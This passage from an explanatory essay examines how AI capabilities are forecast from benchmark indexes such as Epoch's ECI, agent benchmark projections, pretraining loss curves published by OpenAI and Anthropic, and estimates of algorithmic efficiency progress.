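Here θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means scores rise from low to high over a narrow range of capability, which happens when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. The fitting procedure adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The formula contains no dates or compute figures, so any trend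 over time comes from the scores alone.

Two models that have no useful test in common can still be compared through other models' overlapping results. In Epoch AI's data for the index, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of about 126. It scores 92% on GSM8K but 1% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a harder set of contest maths problems. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, and scores 87% on the OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. Neither GSM8K nor FrontierMath is much use for comparing these two models directly, but many models in between have taken overlapping sets of tests that link them.

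The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models have meaning, and a model's value can shift slightly when Epoch adds new results for other models.

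A forecaster who can estimate a future model's ECI can calculate its expected score on any benchmark in the index. The formula works best for benchmarks with many results, explaining on average 81% of the variation for those with more than 40 scores and 71% for those with more than 25. New benchmarks are harder to predict because most models still score near zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, and compare this to Owen's finding that forecasts are especially hard before the steep part of the sigmoid.

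Models with similar ECIs can also score very differently on the same benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and a 70-billion-parameter model in the DeepSeek-R1 series both have an ECI of about 136 in Epoch's data, but the Claude model scores 22% on the contest problems and the DeepSeek model scores 51%. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tend to beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fall short on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI separately analysed much the same data and found a second component, which he called "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and maths.

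The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards maths and reasoning, and that it covers ordinary work poorly. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without changing the questions. Developers can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open models do this more aggressively.

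These objections are serious when the ECI is treated as a measure of general intelligence, but weaker when it is used to forecast scores on similar benchmarks. Some evidence also suggests that it captures more than the benchmark scores used to compute it. The research group METR rates models by the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. The ECI's capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare. But many of METR's tasks involve software, so this result provides little evidence about abilities far from coding and maths.

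### Forecasts of agents for early 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo as a shared scale to forecast how well agents would do in January 2026. Elo is a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Developers no longer published training compute for most leading models, so the researchers predicted Elo from release dates. They fitted a straight line using only models that set a new high when they came out. They then fitted a sigmoid to predict each benchmark score from Elo, using all the models for which they had results.

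One study compared six forecasting methods on 38 older models. Predicting Elo from release date, then score from Elo, gave a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models, compared with 12.5 for predicting score directly from date. Using the first principal component instead of Elo reduced the error slightly, to 8.2 points, but Elo ratings were available for more of the leading models. Dates worked better than compute, probably because they also reflect improvements in algorithms. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

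Agent scores depend heavily on the software around the model, including its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with the researchers' simple set-up and 62% in the best public system. The researchers therefore made separate forecasts for simple and optimized set-ups, except on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where a score of 1 matches human experts.

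Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple set-up | Forecast, optimized set-up | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

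The optimized forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast was much too low, but it assumed little effort to optimize the agent, and the best score covers only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach the expert level around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents reached it about a year before the central estimate, but within that very wide interval.

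The simple forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also too low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites a score of 59.9% for GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, on a leaderboard where agents work only through a command line. Pimpale's group had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because the forecasts excluded models trained to reason at length before answering. The results on Cybench and RE-Bench are consistent with that warning. The survey median was about as far off as the optimized forecast on the first two benchmarks, but almost exactly right on RE-Bench.

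The miss on SWE-bench Verified is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, the same figure the forecast gave for a single agent. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that problems or solutions from the test have ended up in training data. If contamination had already raised the best score by the end of 2025, the forecast overestimated coding ability by more than the 6-point gap.

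## What loss and compute say about frontier models

Some forecasters have used loss rather than benchmarks to estimate when models could do people's work. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the best-known version, the Direct Approach, in 2023. It estimates how much training compute a model would need for its text to be hard to tell from a person's.

### From loss to indistinguishable text

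Imagine a judge who knows exactly how likely a person is to write each token, and how likely the model is. The judge reads a text that a person wrote, and each token adds a little evidence that the writer was human. The average amount per token is L(C) − e, the part of the loss that more training could still remove. Starting from even odds, the judge reaches odds of r to one after about K tokens:

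K = ln(r) / (L(C) − e)

The Hoffmann formula gives a removable loss of about 0.155 for a compute-optimal run of 10^25 FLOP. At that loss, the judge would reach odds of ten to one after about 15 tokens.

Real people are much worse judges, and Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted for that. To show how much the adjustment matters, the table gives the compute a model would need to keep the judge below ten-to-one odds. These figures are rough calculations using the Hoffmann formula, separate from Barnett and Besiroglu's own estimates.

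| Length of text | Perfect judge | Judge who uses a tenth of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP | 8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 1,000 tokens | 8 × 10^36 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.7 × 10^43 FLOP | 8 × 10^36 FLOP |

A tenfold change in the length of the text or the skill of the judge changes the compute estimate by a factor of about three million, because the reducible loss shrinks slowly as compute grows. Most of the table also lies far outside the range Hoffmann's group tested.

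Inferring ability from text is the more controversial step. A model whose scientific papers were indistinguishable from a scientist's could presumably do the thinking behind them, so Barnett and Besiroglu treated their result as an upper bound on the compute needed to replace people at such work. But loss is a seriously flawed measure of ability because it averages over all tokens, and few of the tokens in a paper carry its argument. A model could close most of the gap in loss by getting better at predicting names and phrasing, and still make a fatal error in a proof.

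A model can also be very capable without writing like a person. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite loss but could be arbitrarily capable. In 2026, models began producing major mathematical results with far less than 10^30 FLOP of training compute. These results are consistent with an upper bound, but they show that the bound can be too loose to help predict dates.

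### Extending benchmark trends

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (September 2025) extended trends on existing benchmarks. It projected that by 2030 AI would be able to write complex scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols.

Only the maths projection has an obvious early check, since the other two can't be proven wrong before 2030. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest level, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 it was 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). This is indirect evidence, because FrontierMath tests problem-solving rather than formalization, but it suggests that the projected date of 2030 was much too cautious for maths.

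Such projections can be too cautious if the trend speeds up. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score became 90% faster in April 2024. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from that point would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed. Growth in METR's measure, the length of task a model can complete, became 40% faster in October 2024.

A flexible enough curve will fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with all later results. They then repeated the process, adding one data point each time. Their main measure was the average error over the following six months.

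The simplest candidate was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third allowed a single bend. The other five were smoothly accelerating curves. The most extreme of these, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date.

The two separate lines did best on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of maths benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher than the older trend and improved two to three times as fast. But several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. This uncertainty has little effect on forecasts six months ahead, but five years ahead the forecasts from a straight line and a hyperbola differ completely.

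The winning curve also benefits from hindsight. Nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-preview, the earliest one in Epoch AI's table, came out. Testing on later data guards against overfitting, but it can't show that a forecaster would have thought of the right curve in time.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. The analysis may have lacked statistical power, since only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models. The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks, since the other three measures concentrate on programming and maths, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can easily reward a model for getting them right.

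The ECI and METR's task lengths both began growing faster in 2024. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, raises the more basic objection that the two measures might share a flaw, in which case they wouldn't independently confirm an acceleration. Both do draw heavily on software tasks.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Until late 2026, outsiders could compare these trends with loss only for open models, because the leading developers kept their own figures secret. Then OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's pretraining losses, also called log-perplexities, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using them to help pace AI development. He argues that training a model to predict text is the source of its intelligence, and that most other techniques only harness it.

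overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. With natural logarithms, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says the chart uses, the typical probability of the correct token rises from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at a loss of 0.76. At 0.68 it would be 51%.

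Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's window would take about five to six months at the new rate, but 2.7 to 3.6 years at the old one. The new rate is based on less than a year of releases from one company.

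Whether the acceleration will last depends on its cause. A LessWrong comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit. Such a catch-up would produce a steep fall that then levels off. The timing fits this explanation, but the same data would also fit a lasting acceleration.

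Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. A plot against release dates can't separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better data or methods, so it doesn't test a scaling law the way OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast did.

The shape of the curve could also be partly an artefact, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 900, the loss per token is 0.90 for a model whose tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 for one whose tokenizer splits it into 900 longer tokens. Longer tokens could have hidden some improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but they are a less likely explanation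 for the flat stretch after GPT-4o.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised another possibility, that recent models do better on code because developers train them on more of it. Ivanov checked this on open models and found that losses on code, web text and miscellaneous data correlate strongly. This eases the concern, but it is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's models.

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we would not know what the model could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A comment in an older forum discussion, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, made the same point about GPT-3. According to the comment, a model that scored 0.95 bits per character on a standard text was a toy, one that scored 0.90 was largely useless, and one that scored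 0.80 was useful, but nobody could have known this beforehand from the scores alone.

Pachocki's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 has this weakness. The loss range is precise, but "transformative" could mean many things, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm the expectation. A much better test would be for OpenAI to name tasks that its current models fail and predict the loss at which a model would pass them.

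### What reinforcement learning changes

The flat part of OpenAI's curve is a bigger problem for forecasters than the steep part. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period, the ECI rose from 126 to 152. A forecaster in 2023 who was told GPT-5.2's loss and nothing else about the model would have expected almost no progress.

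Much of the progress that pretraining loss doesn't capture came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks. It has made models much better at maths and coding, partly by training them to reason at length before answering. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect these gains because developers measure it before this stage.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. He supports his argument with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version applies Epoch AI's method to a mix of internal and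 external benchmarks.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists the loss and index figures below. The last column adds Epoch AI's public scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | nearly equal | 130 | 130.0 |
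| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | to one | 133 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | another | 140 | 141.6 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, although the two models have almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same two scores and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. Epoch AI's scores show the same pattern, and its uncertainty ranges for GPT-4.5 (131 to 139) and o3 (144 to 149) don't overlap. Because the two indexes share a method, their agreement mainly confirms that the pattern isn't a result of Anthropic's choice of internal tests.

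Loss is still informative in this table. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answer without long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. That fits Kaplan's view that loss is a good guide to what pretraining contributes. Loss is a less reliable guide when a forecaster compares models whose later training differs.

The loss figures for the Claude models cannot be compared with OpenAI's. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. A lower loss for one company would not show that its models predict text better.

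Ivanov tried to measure how much progress loss misses. The study took 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and calculated the loss of each one's base model in a way that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. It then fitted a straight-line formula:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c is the yearly rise in scores among models with the same loss, estimated at 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so 52% of that pace would remain even if loss stopped falling.

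The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores, a good fit for something so simple. But the sample was only 19 models, and the date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning at test time. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. OpenAI's flat stretch suggests the share can be far higher than half when a company's pretraining stalls, and it was presumably lower before reasoning models existed.

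Loss may again be falling as ability rises. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. A forecaster can't tell from these results how much of the higher score came from pretraining.

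### Algorithmic progress and forecasts from compute

Compute is also an unreliable basis for forecasts because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of it. Ho and colleagues estimated that this algorithmic progress improves efficiency about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years.

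Forecasts based on raw compute can be badly wrong, as Anthropic's recent models show. Sam McCandlish, who also co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. 机器之心 reports that some of these models advanced the frontier. Meta had already used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama model in 2024, so most of the 2026 Claude models used less than three times as much. A scaling law fitted to the Llama family would have predicted only a small improvement.

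A forecaster can correct for this by multiplying compute by an efficiency factor, but errors in the assumed annual rate of progress compound quickly. GPT-4 came out about three and a half years before September 2026. Over that time, sixfold annual progress multiplies efficiency by about 530, while threefold progress multiplies it by about 47. This uncertainty is larger than the difference in raw compute between most frontier models.

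Estimates of how fast training efficiency improves vary a lot. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or a little under twofold a year.

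This doesn't refute the sixfold estimate. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, using public methods, fairly easy tests and about a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. Ho's group used the benchmark scores of finished models, which also reflect later training. Some improvements may also help large models more than small ones. But the gap shows that algorithmic progress has no single rate, so a forecaster has to use one that matches both the scale and the kind of training being forecast.

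The importance of data also explains why scaling laws go out of date. Training on a better collection of text changes the constants in the formula, so a curve fitted to models trained on older text describes a training method that developers no longer use. Patel and Han compared their models by benchmark scores because the models had learned from different collections of text, which meant their losses on a fixed text were not comparable.

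Kaplan has written that algorithmic progress drove most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, but he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if developers need large amounts of compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. In that case, a company's total computing power may be a better guide to its future models than the size of any one training run.

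The rate of algorithmic progress may also change. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that he expects AI to contribute to them. If that happens, forecasts that extend the past rate of improvement will again be too low, even if they estimate future compute correctly.
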